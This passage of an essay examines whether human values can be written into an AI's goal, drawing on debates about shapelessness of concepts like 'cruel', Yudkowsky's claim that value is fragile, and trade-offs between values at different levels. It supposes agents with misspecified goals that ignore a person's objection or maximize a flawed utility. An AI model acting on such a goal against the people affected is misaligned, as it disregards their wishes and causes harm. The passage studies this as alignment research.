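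Grau replies that attachment to an individual needs no deeper justification. Someone who asks for one usually assumes that a concern is reasonable only if it makes the world go better, but the concern for making the world go better has no deeper justification either. This seems a fair answer to the charge of irrationality, though it won't persuade anyone who lacks the attachment. The dispute matters less for an agent that acts on other people's behalf. If the woman would object to the swap, an agent whose goal doesn't distinguish between the two husbands will ignore her objection, whether or not Parfit could have talked her out of it.

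### Is there a pattern behind "cruel"?

So far we have assumed that someone could describe in other terms what people value, given enough variables. An argument in John McDowell's 1981 essay *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* casts doubt on this. His target was *non-cognitivism*, the view that moral judgments express attitudes and don't describe facts. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, reconstructs the argument from four premises:

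1. Some moral concepts genuinely apply to things, so that using them is more than letting off steam.
2. If non-cognitivism is true, every concept that genuinely applies picks out a natural kind, meaning roughly a kind that could appear in a scientific account of the world, with no value built in.
3. If a concept picks out a natural kind, an outsider could in principle learn which things it covers, including new cases, without trying to understand why the community cares about them.
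4. For at least one moral concept that genuinely applies, no outsider could do this.

Premises 3 and 4 imply that at least one such concept doesn't pick out a natural kind. Premises 1 through 4 together imply that non-cognitivism is false.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes Margaret Little's examples of cruelty, which include kicking a dog, mocking someone who is easily hurt, and leaving a person off a guest list by mistake. The pain of a spinal tap, by contrast, isn't cruel. Little doubts that anyone can say what the cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty. An anthropologist who recorded only movements and sounds couldn't tell which other acts belong on the list.

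The philosopher R. M. Hare objected that a person who cares nothing for kindness could still predict what others would call kind. Blomberg thinks this begs the question, because it assumes that "kind" has a purely descriptive sense. But he also finds the argument Hare opposed weak, since it depends on an intuition about the outsider that people can reasonably reject. Some non-cognitivists deny the first premise, and others deny the second.

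A goal's designer can set non-cognitivism aside and needs only the intermediate conclusion, which philosophers call *shapelessness*. Väyrynen states it as the claim that the things an evaluative term covers share no real similarity that we can understand in non-evaluative terms. Shapelessness is compatible with *supervenience*, which *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) summarizes as the claim that there is no evaluative difference without a non-evaluative one. In the terms used here, supervenience means that value is a function of the complete description of the world, including its history, while shapelessness means that nobody could describe the cells of the value partition without using value terms.

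*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith 2000) starts from the way descriptive information changes our moral verdicts. We judge a broken promise wrong, then right when we learn that breaking it saved a life, then wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) sets out Jackson, Pettit and Smith's case against shapelessness. People learn a moral concept from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new ones, and the best explanation is that they have picked up a pattern the examples share. The pattern may be a long list of alternatives, and people may be unable to state it. But if there were no pattern, it would be incredible that they apply the word as consistently as they do.

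Tsu collects four answers:

- A pattern that people can learn should be short enough to state, but nobody has stated one, even for "game".
- Psychological experiments by Eleanor Rosch suggest that people learn typical examples and not common features, since they recognize a robin as a bird faster than a penguin.
- People reason with defaults that have exceptions. They conclude that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird, then withdraw this when they hear that Tweety is a penguin.
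- What unites the cases may lie in people's shared responses and way of life. A foreigner can watch an elderly Chinese man in a colourful costume dance for his aged parents many times without seeing why this is an act of filial piety.

These answers support shapelessness less than Tsu suggests. A typical example combined with a measure of resemblance is a rule for sorting cases, and so is a list of defaults with exceptions. Even shared responses occur in physical brains. If each of the brain's roughly $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ connections stored a few bits, the brain would store something like $10^{15}$ bits, hundreds of thousands of times fewer than it takes to specify the microstate of a cubic centimetre of argon. So the way one person sorts cases into cruel and not cruel very probably has a finite physical description.

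But that conclusion is much weaker than it sounds. A description of that size is useless to anyone writing down a goal. It would also reproduce the person's mistakes, whereas shapelessness concerns the cases in which the word applies correctly. And if the pattern refers to people's responses, finding it means studying what people value, which McDowell could accept.

Väyrynen objects instead that "horse", "red" and "painful" may be just as hard to define without using those words, in which case shapelessness isn't unique to values. This seems to me the most useful objection here.

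Very different physical arrangements can also share thermodynamic properties, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* notes. Temperature, for example, tracks energy of motion in a gas but not in a set of nuclear spins. But one short formula, $1/T = dS/dE$, covers both, and nobody has a comparable formula for cruelty. People can still teach a concept without a formula, as they do when they teach one another "horse" by pointing at horses. Language models can already apply "cruel" to many new cases much as people do, but they learned from text full of people's reasons for calling things cruel, so they are hardly outsiders in McDowell's sense.

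### Does it follow that value is fragile?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless goals that inherit human values in detail shape it. He imagines minds that have nearly all of these values and lack just one:

- A mind without boredom finds the single best experience and replays it until the end of time.
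- A mind that values the feelings people enjoy, but not what the feelings are about, feels that it is making discoveries and helping friends while doing neither.
- A mind that places no value on conscious experience makes real discoveries, with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that this one is possible.

He doesn't think that every omission would be this bad, only that more than one would.

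The claim that values are fragile is different from the claim that they are complicated, though the two are easy to confuse. Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* measures complexity by how much data an AI's preferences would have to contain for it to act well without learning anything more from people. A long description can still be robust, as when a digital photograph looks the same with a few wrong pixels, and a short one can be fragile, as when one wrong digit makes a telephone number useless.

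Shapelessness supports the claim about complexity, because if no physical description captures cruelty, any goal written in physical terms will get some cases wrong. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, there is a pattern that a machine could in principle learn from examples. Neither view implies anything about how much harm a given mistake would do.

*On the fragility of values* argues that values are fairly robust once someone has spelled them out, and that the fragile part is defining them in the first place. A short calculation supports the first half. Let $U$ be the correct utility function, and suppose the agent maximizes $U + W$, where $W$ is an error that lies between 0 and 1 in every state. If $x^*$ is the truly best state and $y$ is the one the agent chooses, then

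$$U(y) + W(y) \geq U(x^*) + W(x^*), \quad \text{so} \quad U(y) \geq U(x^*) - 1.$$

The agent loses at most one unit, however hard it optimizes, but only if the error is small in every state. The railway agent in the opening section had an error in only one state, but that error was as large as the gap between the best and worst outcomes. Leaving out boredom is the same kind of mistake, because it gives an endlessly repeated day the same value as a varied life.

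A commenter in the same discussion objects that the world can contain plenty of something that isn't part of anyone's goal. Nobody is trying to maximize carbon dioxide, yet the modern world produces a great deal. Many things people value, perhaps including autonomy, may also be useful enough that an agent would protect them even if its goal didn't include them. Yudkowsky answers that, in the case of boredom, most agents would need only a limited amount of novelty. They would explore until they found a good enough option, then repeat it. This argument is convincing, but each of the other values needs its own, and his sweeping conclusion depends on whether those arguments hold.

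### Caring at several levels at once

Suppose that 500 feral goats live on an island with the last trees of a species, and the goats eat every seedling. Caring about animals' experiences gives someone a reason not to shoot the goats, and caring about ecosystems gives someone a reason to shoot them. Often the same person has both reasons and isn't confused about any fact.

Descriptions of a fluid at two levels give different information, but they can't conflict like this because they describe the same system. If the local densities implied that the total mass was about to rise and the totals implied that it wasn't, one of the calculations would contain an error.

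The mathematics of coarse-graining can still represent the conflict. Let $f_1$ record how the goats are doing and $f_2$ how the trees are doing. A goal that gives weight to both might be

$$U(x) = w_1 V_1(f_1(x)) + w_2 V_2(f_2(x)).$$

This goal meets the opening section's condition for fitting the partition that records $f_1$ and $f_2$ together. A goal over macrostates can therefore include values at different levels, but it is difficult to say where the weights come from.

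Physics has a case that looks similar. Melting a mole of ice takes about 6,010 joules of energy, which counts against melting, and adds about 22 joules per kelvin of entropy, which counts in favour. Energy is a property of each microstate, while entropy in Boltzmann's sense belongs to a whole macrostate, so two levels of description are in competition. At normal pressure, the ice melts when

$$6{,}010 - 22\,T < 0,$$

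which is above about 273 K. The temperature sets the exchange rate between energy and entropy, and anyone can read it from a thermometer. No instrument gives the exchange rate between goats and trees.

People can supply their own rate for trading one value against another. Nozick mentions someone with a fixed schedule of trade-offs between total happiness and equality. Equality, unlike happiness, is a property of the whole distribution, so no single person has it, just as no single molecule has a temperature. But many people have no such schedule and would refuse to say how many goats a species of tree is worth. Their preferences may leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, and then no single utility function represents those preferences.

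Adding up value at different levels may also count the same value twice. Physicists don't add the energy of a gas to the energies of its molecules, because they are the same energy. If a 600-year-old college closed and every teacher and student found an equally suitable place elsewhere, some people would say that nothing of value was lost, and others that the college mattered in its own right. They could disagree about this even if they agreed on everything that happened to everyone involved.

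### Which differences defeat the analogy

The analogy cannot justify a goal, because no experiment can decide between values. A physicist can defend a macrovariable by showing that its laws work, but no amount of extra detail or better mathematics would support a choice of values in the same way. People also care about histories and particular individuals, so a description can keep everything relevant to the future and still leave out something relevant to a goal. An agent that assumed otherwise would treat stolen property as a gift once the theft was forgotten, and a copy of someone's husband as the original.

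The remaining differences limit the analogy but don't defeat it. The man in the hospice shows that a goal may need fine distinctions that a physicist would ignore, but those distinctions can still be macrovariables. If "cruel" has no short definition, people will have to convey it through examples and corrections, and the resulting errors will be more dangerous in a powerful optimizer than in a weak one. When levels conflict, the goal can still be written as a function of macrostates if people can settle on the weights. If they can't, an agent has at most a partial ranking.
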